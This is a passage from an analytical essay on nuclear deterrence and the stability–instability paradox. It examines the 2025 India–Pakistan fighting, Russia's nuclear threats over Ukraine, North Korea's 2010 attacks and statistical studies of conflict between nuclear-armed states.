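That night India struck at least eleven military sites, including seven air bases, cratering runways at some and hitting large hangars at others. Commercial satellite images confirm damage at most of the bases, though Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on such imagery, judged that none of it would have put a base out of action. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles armed with conventional warheads, the first time it had used such weapons against India, and said it had caused major damage at fifteen Indian air bases. India admitted limited damage at four places. Clary found no clear images of significant damage at any Indian base and thinks most of the missiles missed or were intercepted.

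Each side says the other escalated first. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters in an interview republished by BusinessWorld that India's strike on Nur Khan air base, "close to our capital", had left Pakistan no option but to retaliate. But Indian officials reported missile attacks on their bases from 1.40 a.m. Indian time, about 80 minutes before explosions at Nur Khan woke people in Islamabad. If the Indian officials' times are right, Pakistan began its attack before India struck Nur Khan. Nobody outside the two governments has been able to confirm those times.

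Nur Khan also mattered because it shares a large military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear forces, although the division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base. Clary concludes that India wanted to frighten Pakistan's leaders without attacking their nuclear command, but he told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended.

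Rumours also spread that India had bombed a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha air base. The Indian air force denied it, and in 2025 Clary found almost no evidence for it. In August 2026 Chauhan, by then retired, offered a partial explanation, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). He said India had sent loitering munitions to the Sargodha area. These drones circle in search of a radar and then dive on it, and one may have found no radar and come down on the site by accident.

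If so, this is the kind of accident that makes a small war between nuclear powers dangerous. An officer in a bunker at Kirana Hills could not have told a stray drone from the start of an attack on Pakistan's arsenal. Nothing suggests that Pakistan reacted to such a hit, and it may not have noticed one.

At 7.30 a.m. Pakistani time on 10 May, Reuters reported, citing the military, that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Three hours later Khawaja Asif, again defence minister, said no meeting had been scheduled. The announcement was the most open nuclear signal of the four days, and Pakistan withdrew it, probably because ceasefire talks were under way. Clary judges that both sides made fewer public nuclear threats than in many earlier crises.

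### Who arranged the ceasefire

The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, that morning. The State Department published its summary of the call at about 8 a.m. Pakistani time, half an hour after the nuclear announcement. The announcement may have prompted the call, but the exact sequence is unclear. In the summary, Rubio offered American help in starting "constructive talks". The offer mattered because Pakistan has wanted outside involvement in the Kashmir dispute for decades and India has always refused it.

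Pakistan's director general of military operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart by hotline at 9.15 a.m. Indian time and got no answer. Indian officials say their general was in meetings. The two generals spoke at 1.15 p.m. and agreed to stop firing at 3.30 p.m. Two hours later President Trump announced the ceasefire and said the United States had mediated it.

India has rejected that description ever since. Its foreign secretary told a parliamentary committee that the two militaries had arranged the pause between themselves. India also denied Rubio's announcement that it had agreed to broader talks at a neutral site, and denied that offers of trade had influenced it. According to the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, General N. S. Raja Subramani, Chauhan's successor, said in November 2026 that India had stopped because it had achieved its objectives. Trump said in his 2026 State of the Union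 address that without American efforts the conflict "would have been a nuclear war".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The generals made the final agreement by hotline, as India says, but Clary finds that the United States played a major part in getting Pakistan to ask for it. Trump's claim about nuclear war is much harder to support. No public evidence shows that either government was about to use a nuclear weapon, though *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) grants that he had a point about the danger.

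Pakistan's planners at Kargil hoped that fear of nuclear war would bring in foreign governments on their side. In 2025 that fear did bring in the United States, but Pakistan gained little. India kept the water treaty suspended and did not open talks on Kashmir.

### India's new policy and its first test

In a televised address on 12 May 2025, Modi said that India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, that it would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", and that it would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. His government also said it would treat a future attack as an act of war. Modi was using "blackmail" to describe a nuclear shield. The word normally means a demand backed by a threat, and Pakistan had demanded nothing of India.

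Indian officials have repeated the policy many times. The Indian diplomat Anmol Sher Bedi did so on 9 October 2026 at the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, in a reply to Pakistan's representative, Tahir Andrabi. According to IANS's *'We will not bow to nuclear blackmail'* (2026), Bedi described a cycle in which Pakistan provokes, denies responsibility and then appeals for restraint. He also attacked Pakistan's call for nuclear cooperation, citing the network through which A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in its nuclear programme, had sold weapons technology abroad.

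Pakistan describes the same events as Indian aggression. When India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, threatened a response more powerful than any earlier Indian operation, Pakistan's Foreign Office called his words belligerent and promised to meet any attack with force, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan issues Blunt Warning to New Delhi* (2026).

India's declared policy gives it a reason to retaliate that voters will remember, but the government still decides which attacks to blame on Pakistan. When a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025, killing more than a dozen people, the government called it a terrorist attack but did not strike Pakistan.

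India and Pakistan had not fought again by late November 2026, though each still barred the other's aircraft from its airspace. Violence in Indian-held Kashmir was very low. *India: Residual Threat in J&K* (Kakkar, 2026) reports that militants killed four members of the security forces there in the first eleven months of 2026, against 16 in the same period of 2025. It was the first year since 1989 with fewer than ten such deaths. Deaths had already been falling for years before Operation Sindoor, from 56 in 2020 to 30 in 2022, though Indian officials might credit the operation. Kakkar gives much of the credit to arrests and the seizure of property, which have left militants with few local recruits.

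### Rockets, submarines and nuclear postures

In August 2025, Pakistan announced a new army rocket force that would operate its conventional missiles separately from its nuclear ones. Zamir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador, writes in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (2026) that Pakistan did not fire its Babur or Shaheen missiles during the 2025 fighting because it assigns them to nuclear missions and India might have mistaken their launch for a nuclear attack. He says a separate force lets Pakistan retaliate forcefully without that risk.

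If Pakistan separates its conventional missiles more clearly from its nuclear ones, a limited war could be safer for both countries. But if Kapur's escalation-risk version of the argument is right, the separation would also weaken Pakistan's nuclear shield, because India would have less to fear from the conventional missiles.

Pakistan has not given up its nuclear threats. Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division for many years and still advises the National Command Authority, set out its posture at a conference in Islamabad in October 2026. *Pakistan steps up strategic rhetoric*, a Tribune article by a former chairman of India's National Security Advisory Board, reports that Kidwai called for "Quid Pro Quo Plus", meaning that Pakistan should punish any Indian attack more heavily than the attack deserved. The article takes this to mean conventional punishment and infers that Pakistan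 now believes it can match India without nuclear weapons. Pakistan has nevertheless kept full spectrum deterrence and the short-range Nasr missile, and its Shaheen-3 missile can reach targets 2,750 kilometres away.

The two arsenals are close in size. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated in its 2026 yearbook that India had 190 warheads and Pakistan had 170, according to The Wire. SIPRI also listed 12 Indian warheads as deployed. Every earlier edition had counted the whole Indian arsenal as in storage.

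SIPRI estimated only that India "may have started" to put a few warheads on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols, The News reported. India's World notes that India's defence ministry has not confirmed any of this. Some Pakistani commentators treat the estimate as fact, and Akram suggests that the warheads may be on all three of India's missile submarines.

A submarine at sea is hard to find, so warheads aboard one would strengthen India's second-strike capability. India probably wants to be sure it can retaliate, against China as well as Pakistan, though Kidwai sees the submarines as evidence that it is preparing to strike first. Safehouse Briefing's *On the Horizon* (2026) notes that a force aimed only at Pakistan would not need India's longer-range missiles or so much investment in submarines. India still promises not to use nuclear weapons first, although Singh publicly questioned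 that promise in 2019.

### How much protection Pakistan still has

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days before India struck | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Deepest Indian strikes | Just across the Line of Control | Balakot, outside Kashmir | Punjab, Sindh and the edge of Islamabad |
| India's declared targets | Militant launch pads | A militant camp | Militant sites, then radars and air bases |
| Pakistan's military reply | None that it announced | Air raid and air battle | Air battle, drones and ballistic missiles |
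| Most open nuclear signal | A minister's warning | National Command Authority meeting | Report of a meeting, then a denial |

The simplest interpretation is that Pakistan's nuclear shield has weakened. In 2025 India attacked places it had treated as out of bounds in 2008, even though Pakistan had since added the Nasr missile to its arsenal. Each crisis also gave Indian leaders some evidence that India could survive the next step.

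This reading assumes that nuclear weapons had kept India from making such strikes before, but Menon gave mostly other reasons for not bombing Muridke in 2008. By 2025 India had missiles that could hit a chosen building in Pakistan from Indian airspace, and its government had made retaliation part of its appeal to voters. Those changes could have led to the strikes even if Indian leaders feared nuclear war as much as ever.

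Akram argues that the shield still works. He notes that India did not invade or use Cold Start in 2019 or 2025, and says Pakistan's nuclear deterrence "obviously" enforced this restraint. That is less obvious than he suggests, because India wanted to punish Pakistan, which did not require an invasion, and a ground war would have been long and costly even without nuclear weapons. In 2025 both air forces kept their piloted aircraft on their own side of the border, which Clary attributes to each side's respect for the other's air defences.

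Still, military convenience does not fully explain the limits India observed. On the first night it left Pakistan's air defences alone and probably lost aircraft as a result. It launched no ground offensive, although it had invaded Pakistan in 1965, and it accepted a ceasefire while claiming the upper hand. Clary, who has no stake in the argument, concludes that nuclear weapons "heavily conditioned" how both sides behaved. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) explains the ending similarly, drawing on the idea that the two governments share a fear of nuclear war, and so each trusts the other not to force it to choose between a humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation.

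The remaining possibility is that India now uses its own arsenal as cover, as Snyder's version of the paradox predicts for the state with the stronger army. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* cites India's growing willingness to use conventional force as an example of the paradox, and the Dawn analyst fears that warheads at sea will make Indian leaders more confident still. Warheads at sea cannot explain the May 2025 strikes, since SIPRI's assessment describes January 2026 and every earlier edition listed India's warheads as in storage, but India could already retaliate with nuclear weapons from land and air.

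Snyder's version explains why India felt able to strike at all, but it predicts a much bigger attack, because a government that was sure the war would stay conventional could have used its whole army. India behaved as though the nuclear risk was low for a small strike and high for a large one. Kapur's version is based on the same pattern of risk, which also allows the strong state to reply, as long as the reply stays small.

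The evidence suggests that Pakistan's nuclear weapons still deter an Indian invasion but no longer prevent air and missile strikes, if they ever did. Nobody knows how large those strikes can become before Pakistan considers a nuclear response, but each crisis has come closer to that point.

Both countries have also adopted rules that make the next exchange harder to stop. The Week reported that Chauhan told an interviewer that one principle of India's strategy was to deliver the last blow, and that India had approved further strikes on Sargodha even after Pakistan had asked to talk. Kidwai wants Pakistan's blow to be the heavier one. If both governments follow these rules, neither can accept the other's strike as the last. The final night of fighting in May 2025 was so confused that each side could claim to have ended with the advantage.

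## Russia in Ukraine and North Korea in 2010

Unlike India and Pakistan, Ukraine and South Korea have no nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to defend South Korea, but no country has made that promise to Ukraine. When Russia or North Korea uses its nuclear arsenal to limit the response to an attack, it has to deter the victim's supporters as well as the victim.

### Crimea, 2014

In February 2014 protesters drove Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, from power. Within days, soldiers in unmarked uniforms occupied government buildings and surrounded Ukrainian bases in Crimea, the home of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March. President Vladimir Putin at first denied that the soldiers were Russian but later admitted it, as The Korea Herald reported. The seizure was a successful fait accompli. Ukrainian troops hardly fought, no other country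 sent forces to help them, and Russia still holds Crimea.

Putin made no public nuclear threat at the time. A year later, he was asked in a television documentary whether he could have put nuclear forces on alert, and he said he had been "ready to do this", according to RFE/RL's *Putin Was 'Ready For Nuclear Alert'* (2015). He had not known whether the West would intervene. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that he also said these forces were always at high readiness, and that he had rejected some military experts' advice to use every available means of deterrence. His remarks suggest he had thought about nuclear weapons, but the remarks were also a convenient warning to anyone who hoped to reverse the annexation.

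Russia probably could have taken Crimea without a nuclear arsenal. Ukraine had a new interim government and a neglected army, and Russian troops were gathering on its eastern border. The arsenal better explains why no Western government seriously considered driving Russia out, but it is only one explanation. The United States and Britain had given Ukraine assurances in 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but they had not promised to fight for it.

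### The invasion of 2022

In December 2021, two months before it invaded, Russia massed a large army near Ukraine's border and demanded that NATO stop expanding, seek Russian permission for exercises in Eastern Europe, and withdraw its forces from the former Warsaw Pact states. It also wanted American nuclear weapons out of Europe. Western governments offered talks but insisted that Ukraine could choose its own alliances.

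Russia then attempted another, much larger fait accompli. Its leaders meant to topple the Ukrainian government within 72 hours, according to *The Long Shadow*, a study of Russian nuclear threats by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* describes a plan to take Kyiv in days and the whole country in weeks or months.

The invasion began on 24 February 2022, shortly after a large Russian nuclear exercise. Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrence forces onto "high combat alert", complaining of sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO officials. His defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said command posts had taken on more staff. American officials saw no sign of movement in the nuclear forces themselves.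 The United States postponed and later cancelled a missile test to avoid misunderstanding, while Russia tested its new Sarmat missile in April.

The exercise and the first warning came so early that Russian leaders had probably planned to use their nuclear arsenal to keep NATO out, which would have made the invasion look safer to them. They had reason to worry about NATO. According to CNAS (2023), another Washington research institute, the Kremlin regards NATO as the stronger conventional force. But Russian leaders also expected to win before anyone could intervene, so, like the planners of Kargil, they might have invaded even without nuclear weapons.

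Russia's invasion of Ukraine combines the two versions of the stability–instability paradox. Russia had a stronger army than Ukraine and attacked with much of it, as Snyder's version would predict. Against NATO, Russia was the weaker side and relied on the fear of escalation, as in Kapur's version. The attack was limited only in that Russia kept the war out of NATO countries.

### Threats to defend annexed land

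In August and September 2022 Ukraine counterattacked in the Kherson and Kharkiv regions. Putin called up reservists and said he would use every available means to defend Russia's territory. On 30 September he announced that Russia was annexing the Ukrainian regions of Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, although it did not fully control any of them. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had already said that any land added to Russia's constitution would be "under the full protection of the state", and that Russian military doctrine would apply to it.

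Russia hoped that annexing the regions would make a Ukrainian attempt to recover them look like an attack on Russia. Pakistan could not make India's attempt to recover the Kargil peaks look like an attack on Pakistan, because it denied that its soldiers held them.

Ukraine ignored the claim. Its troops retook the town of Lyman, in Donetsk, the day after the annexation ceremony. On 11 November they entered Kherson city, the only regional capital Russia had captured since February. Russia had withdrawn its soldiers across the Dnipro river and did not use nuclear weapons.

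The weeks in between were probably the most dangerous of the war. On 23 October Shoigu called his Western counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Western officials feared that Russia was inventing a pretext for nuclear use. The *New York Times* later reported that Russian commanders had discussed when they might use nuclear weapons, though Putin had not taken part.

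The United States privately threatened "catastrophic consequences" if Russia used nuclear weapons. American, British and French officials reportedly said they would respond with conventional weapons. In a call on 26 October 2022, India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, warned his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, against nuclear use. Putin said the same day that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons, and Russia soon stopped warning that Ukraine was planning to use a dirty bomb.

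CSIS collected nearly 450 Russian statements, policy announcements and military developments from the first 18 months of the war. Russian threats grew stronger when Russia was losing on the battlefield, and softened after foreign governments objected. The study does not establish which government's pressure mattered most, or whether pressure was the main reason the threats softened.

### Limits on Western arms

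Russia also tried to restrict the weapons Ukraine received. According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Fear and laughing on Russia's nuclear blackmail attempts in Ukraine*, there are strong signs that Russia made nuclear threats in private to stop Western states from sending long-range weapons, combat aircraft and some armoured vehicles. In September 2022 it publicly called longer-range American missiles a "red line". Ukraine eventually received all of these weapons.

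| Weapon or permission | When the limit fell |
|---|---|
| American HIMARS rocket launchers | June 2022 |
| Western main battle tanks | January 2023 |
| British long-range cruise missiles | May 2023 |
| American ATACMS missiles | October 2023 |
| American weapons against targets in Russia near Kharkiv | May 2024 |
| F-16 fighters | Allowed in May 2023, in Ukraine by August 2024 |
| American long-range missiles deeper inside Russia | November 2024 |

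Each Western step was too small to give Russia a good reason to attack NATO. The West was in effect using salami tactics itself, and its nuclear weapons helped protect it. In the first three years of the war, Russia bombed arms depots in Ukraine but not those in Poland and Romania, although it badly wanted to stop the deliveries. The Washington Examiner's *Vladimir Putin's nuclear saber rattling has turned out to be all rattle* quotes the foreign policy scholar Hal Brands, who argues that without the American arsenal, Russia could have coerced Ukraine's suppliers much more brutally.

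### The revised nuclear doctrine

In the nuclear doctrine it published in 2020, Russia listed four circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons:

- reliable information that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies;
- an attack on Russia or its allies with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction;
- an attack on the systems that control its nuclear forces;
- a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence" of the state.

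Ukraine did things that Russia plainly wanted to deter but that were not on this list. In August 2024 its army crossed into Russia's Kursk region and for a time held more than 1,000 square kilometres. Russia spent months driving the Ukrainians out with conventional forces, helped by North Korean troops.

Russian officials and military experts already thought their threats had fallen short, according to *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (2024), a study by the American research organisation CNA. Some proposed changing the nuclear doctrine, leaving arms control agreements or threatening to hit weapons depots in NATO countries with conventional missiles.

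Putin signed a revised nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. It said Russia would treat an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supported it, a description that fit Ukraine and its Western suppliers. The doctrine also lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack, from a threat to the state's existence to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. A mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border could also justify nuclear use.

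The revision did not work as a deterrent. President Biden had allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS missiles deeper into Russia days before Putin signed it, and Ukraine fired some on the day of the signing. Two days later Russia launched a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It could have carried nuclear warheads but did not.

In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia on trucks to attack air bases as far away as Siberia, damaging bombers that belong to Russia's nuclear forces. The attacks have since grown, and the Bulgarian news site Vesti reported a Russian count of 1,246 Ukrainian drones in a single night, 462 of them heading for Moscow. An attack of that size might fit the wording of Russia's revised doctrine, but Russia has not used nuclear weapons.

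Ukraine had good reasons to take these risks. It was fighting for its existence, and it had some reason to doubt the threats, because a nuclear strike would have endangered Russia's relations with China and India and contaminated land that Russia wanted to keep.

### How much of the West's restraint was nuclear

Most analysts agree that Russia's threats did more to keep NATO out of the fighting than to stop its aid. CNA (2025) concludes that Russia deterred direct Western intervention but failed to compel the West to end its military support. Deterrence is usually easier than compellence, and in this case NATO governments could stay out of the war by doing nothing, while ending their aid would have meant publicly abandoning Ukraine. Jyri Lavikainen, a Finnish analyst, observes that Russia had aimed its implicit nuclear threats mainly at preventing intervention anyway.

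Even the claim that Russia's nuclear weapons deterred NATO from intervening is hard to prove. CSIS points out that NATO may never have been willing to send troops. In December 2021, Biden ruled out sending American soldiers to defend Ukraine, so Putin's speech on the first day of the invasion cannot have caused that decision, though Russia's arsenal may have. In March 2022, Biden said that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be "World War III".

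The 1991 Gulf War is a rough comparison. An American-led coalition drove Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, out of Kuwait within months of its invasion. But Iraq was also much weaker than Russia, Kuwait's oil mattered to the coalition, and the UN Security Council had authorised the war. Russia could have vetoed a similar resolution on Ukraine.

Analysts differ more about how much Russia's threats limited arms deliveries. *Shadow of the bomb*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, calls the threats "particularly successful" because Western governments did not set up a no-fly zone and withheld some kinds of military aid. Re: Russia's *The Doctrine of Nuclear Non-Deterrence* (2024) likewise argues that the threats limited the scope and quality of the aid. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* concludes more cautiously that governments resisted the intimidation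 but that it had some success in constraining what they sent. Brands thinks that without nuclear weapons and threats, "Russia might well have lost the war by now".

Fear of nuclear escalation explains some features of the aid that other causes do not. Donors let Ukraine fire their missiles at Russian troops in occupied Ukraine but not at the bases in Russia that supported those troops. A shortage of missiles can explain why Ukraine received few of them, but not this restriction. Other delays had little to do with Russia's nuclear arsenal. Western armies had small stocks, pilots and crews needed training, and a dispute in the US Congress held up a large aid package from late 2023 until April 2024. Some officials also feared a war with Russia even if it stayed conventional.

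Russia's nuclear arsenal probably prevented a Western intervention that was already unlikely, and it made Western aid to Ukraine slower and more restricted. The delays may have cost Ukraine land, because Russia used the winter of 2022–23 to build the minefields and trenches that stopped Ukraine's counteroffensive the following summer. Nobody can say how much more territory Ukraine would have recovered if the tanks, aircraft and missiles had come earlier.

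### The territory Russia still holds

Russia occupied the most land less than a month into the invasion, when it held 27% of Ukraine, including Crimea and the areas its proxies already controlled. 凤凰网's *俄控制乌克兰领土降至20%* (2026), a Chinese report based on American research institutes' data, puts the area at about 160,000 square kilometres. Within a year Russia had lost roughly a third of that land, but slow advances in 2024 and 2025 brought the total back up to nearly 120,000 square kilometres.

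By late 2026 the front had almost stopped moving. Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres in November, after two months of small territorial losses, according to an AFP analysis in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. In the previous two years it took hundreds of square kilometres a month. It now holds about 19% of Ukraine, much of it Crimea and the parts of the eastern Donbas region that separatists controlled before 2022.

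Russia is still demanding land it has failed to capture. Russia and Ukraine met in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 for their first talks since February. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange but remained deadlocked over Russia's demand that Ukraine leave the rest of the Donbas, according to Cole (2026), in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*. Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026), in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*, add that the Russian delegation claimed to have no mandate even to discuss a halt to strikes on Ukraine's power grid.

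Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has offered to freeze the war along the current front. He says Russia wants another 6,000 square kilometres and would lose a million troops taking them (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands*). A freeze would leave Russia with most of what it has taken by force, but not what it has demanded. Russia holds that land with soldiers, mines and drones. Its nuclear weapons have helped mainly by limiting the forces it has to face there.

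### The Cheonan and Yeonpyeong attacks

North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009. On the night of 26 March 2010, an explosion broke the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in half near the disputed sea border with North Korea, and 46 sailors died. In May, a South Korean-led investigation that included foreign experts concluded that a North Korean submarine had torpedoed the ship.

North Korea denied it, and some critics disputed the finding. *Rush to Judgment* pointed to inconsistencies in the investigators' report and called for a new inquiry. Most Western governments accepted the finding.

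South Korea cut most trade with the North and took the matter to the UN Security Council, but did not retaliate militarily. China prevented the Council from acting against North Korea, according to Carnegie Endowment (2010), and the Council's July statement did not name a culprit.

On 23 November North Korea openly shelled Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island near the same sea border, killing two marines and two civilians. The UN Command counted 170 rounds and the South Korean government 230, according to a report by prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC, 2014). South Korean marines fired back about 80 shells. Fighter jets flew to the area but did not attack.

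South Korea came close to doing more. Robert Gates, then the US defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that he feared a dangerous escalation. He, President Obama and other senior officials phoned their South Korean counterparts over several days, and South Korea hit only the batteries that had fired on the island. As in Ukraine, the US government was worried about a wider war and influenced how far its partner would go.

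### What the bomb added in Korea

The strongest evidence that nuclear weapons emboldened North Korea is the timing. In Arms Control Wonk's *Korea* (2010), the analyst Joshua Pollack notes that in the late 1980s North Korea stopped trying to assassinate South Korean leaders and blow up airliners. It returned to deadly attacks only after its second, more successful nuclear test, in 2009. In 2010 it also fired artillery towards the South's islands. The shells landed on the North's side of the sea border in January and on the South's side in August, and South Korea responded only with words.

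Jimbo (2011) adds in *Did Deterrence Against North Korea Fail in 2010?* that North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a new uranium enrichment plant shortly before shelling Yeonpyeong. He interprets this as a signal meant to deter a large military response. It could also have been a bid for negotiations, since a plant that makes material for future bombs offers little protection in an immediate battle.

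Relations between the two Koreas had also worsened since 2008, when a new South Korean government took a harder line, and Pollack treats this as part of the explanation. There were also incidents during the quiet period. North Korean submarines landed infiltrators in the 1990s, and the two navies fought in 1999, 2002 and 2009.

Carlin and Jervis (2015), in *Nuclear North Korea*, doubt that North Korea's nuclear arsenal mattered much. They see the secret attack on the *Cheonan* as a continuation of the long dispute over the sea border, and find no reason to think nuclear weapons affected the decision. They think the shelling of Yeonpyeong may have been meant to make Kim Jong Un, by then his father's chosen successor, look tough. *North Korea's insecurity dilemma* (2010) similarly attributes the North's aggression that year to internal crisis.

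North Korea's most reckless years were 1966 to 1970, long before it had nuclear weapons. In 1968 its commandos tried to reach the South Korean president's residence, and its navy seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship. The next year it shot down an American reconnaissance plane. It is therefore hard to argue that such attacks require nuclear weapons.

South Korea and the United States held back in those years too. Roehrig (2020), in *Reinforcing Deterrence*, attributes this largely to fear of escalation that would endanger Seoul, which is only 35 miles from the border and within range of North Korean artillery. The same fear is enough to explain most of the restraint in 2010, when, according to Pollack, most Western experts did not assume North Korea could fit a nuclear warhead on a missile.

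Pollack replies that artillery cannot explain why North Korea behaved better for two decades while Seoul was just as exposed. But this is about why North Korea attacked, not why South Korea held back. The artillery could have restrained the South throughout, while the North's reasons for attacking changed. Nuclear weapons may have added to North Korea's confidence in 2010, but its shield was already in place and mostly conventional. An attacker without nuclear weapons can still have catastrophic leverage if it can do enough damage to something the victim cannot move or protect.

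North Korea took no territory in 2010 and did not shift the sea border. The attacks also made South Korea more ready to retaliate. Its new defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, told troops to "report after taking action first". On 20 December the marines on Yeonpyeong held another live-fire exercise, and North Korea did not respond, though it had threatened to.

In March 2013 South Korea and the United States signed a plan for joint responses to attacks short of war. Under it, South Korea would lead and could ask for American help. Roehrig thinks Washington joined partly to keep some control over its ally, because American officials found the South's new rules too aggressive.

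Nuclear weapons offer little protection against an opponent that replies in kind. Roy argues in *Why North Korean Nuclear Blackmail Is Unlikely* that North Korea could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a proportionate reply, because using the weapons would get its government destroyed. The threat becomes believable only if enemy forces are about to overthrow that government. He also points to 2015, when landmines maimed two South Korean soldiers and the South resumed propaganda broadcasts across the border. North Korea threatened military action, then asked for talks. Kim Jong Un later credited his nuclear weapons with the peaceful outcome, but Carlin and Jervis found that neither side had mentioned them during the crisis.

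These cases come mostly from before North Korea could threaten American cities. Cohen (2017), in *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options?*, warned that North Korea's earlier behaviour would be a poor guide to what it would do once it had that ability. American officials have treated the ability as real since late 2017. In 2010 the United States could support South Korea without putting its own cities at risk, and it was still anxious to keep the exchange small.

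## What statistical studies find

The evidence in the cases above comes largely from leaders describing their own motives, often years later. Statistical studies instead compare how often states with and without nuclear weapons get into disputes, or get what they demand. Counts of disputes mainly test whether an arsenal encourages attacks. They show little about why a victim held back or whether an attacker kept what it took.

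### Pairs of states, year by year

Most of these studies use the dyad-year, a record of one pair of states in one year, such as India and Pakistan in 1999. Researchers note whether the two states threatened or fought each other that year, and whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons. The conflict data usually come from the Militarized Interstate Dispute dataset, which covers everything from threats of force to war. A regression then compares the three groups, adjusting for other influences on conflict, such as distance, alliances, trade and relative military strength.

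Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, assembled 566,221 such records, covering 167 countries from 1954 to 2010. They scored each record from 0 to 6, combining the level of hostility with the number of deaths. In 99.5% of the records, the two states had no military dispute.

| Nuclear-armed states in the pair | Pairs | Records | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
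| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Pairs of nuclear states have by far the highest average score, but this does not mean that nuclear weapons caused the conflict. The non-nuclear group consists mostly of pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about. Even in the nuclear group, 25 of the 44 pairs, including Britain and France, had no disputes. Five pairs account for more than four-fifths of the group's total score, and India and Pakistan alone account for more than a quarter.

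Conflict may also lead states to build nuclear weapons, because those with dangerous enemies have the most reason to want them. Pakistan started its weapons programme soon after losing the 1971 war. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison 2012), a study of armed conflict from 1945 to 2001, describes the path to nuclear weapons as often violent. Adjusting for two states' past disputes will not fully remove the problem if their rivalry was getting worse just as one of them was finishing its bomb.

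### India and Pakistan before and after the bomb

In his 2007 book *Dangerous Deterrent*, Kapur compared India and Pakistan with themselves at an earlier date rather than with Tanzania and Turkey. He divided the years after the 1971 war into three periods and counted the months in which the two countries had any military confrontation. Waris (2017) reproduces his counts in *Nuclear Deterrence Failure in South Asia*.

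| Period | Months with a dispute | Total months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear capability, 1972–1989 | 30 | 216 | 14% |
| Undeclared capability, 1990–1998 | 73 | 101 | 72% |
| After the nuclear tests, 1998–2002 | 45 | 55 | 82% |

The share of months with a dispute rose about fivefold between the first period and the second. Kapur takes this as support for his view that the danger of escalation protected Pakistan while it made small attacks. But the insurgency in Kashmir broke out in 1989, just before the rise. Comparing the same two countries over time removes the effect of differences between countries, but not the effect of other changes that happened at the same time.

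The 1998 tests are a slightly better experiment, because no new uprising coincided with them. The share rose much less, from 72% to 82%. But it had little room to rise further, and the measure counts a month of war at Kargil the same as a month with a minor clash, so the tests could have made the fighting much worse without adding many months to the count.

The starting date also matters because it leaves out the most violent years of the rivalry. Waris reasonably defends it by arguing that the defeat of 1971 transformed Pakistan's calculations. But as Kapur notes elsewhere, India and Pakistan fought three wars in the 25 years after independence. They then went 28 years without one, and both had undeclared nuclear capability for the last decade of that gap. Someone who counted wars from 1947 could conclude that the bomb had helped keep the peace until Kargil.

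The boundary between periods is also unclear, because states acquire nuclear capability gradually. In *Dangerous Deterrent*, a review of Kapur's book, Ahmed ends the non-nuclear period in 1987 rather than 1989.

According to Ahmed, Kapur also saw a resemblance to Kargil in China's 1969 clash with the Soviet Union on the Ussuri River, when China was a new nuclear power with weaker conventional forces and territorial ambitions. He thought North Korea and Iran were unlikely to act this way because they lacked the same combination of weakness and territorial claims. But North Korea sank the *Cheonan* three years after Kapur's book appeared. Either the theory needs broader conditions, or North Korea attacked for reasons that had little to do with its nuclear weapons, as Carlin and Jervis believe.

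### Rauchhaus's finding and its correction

In 2009, the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus published the best-known study of many countries, *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*. He compared pairs of states worldwide and counted wars separately from lesser disputes. Two nuclear-armed states were far less likely to fight a war than other pairs but more likely to have low-level disputes, as the stability–instability paradox predicts. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more disputes and more wars.

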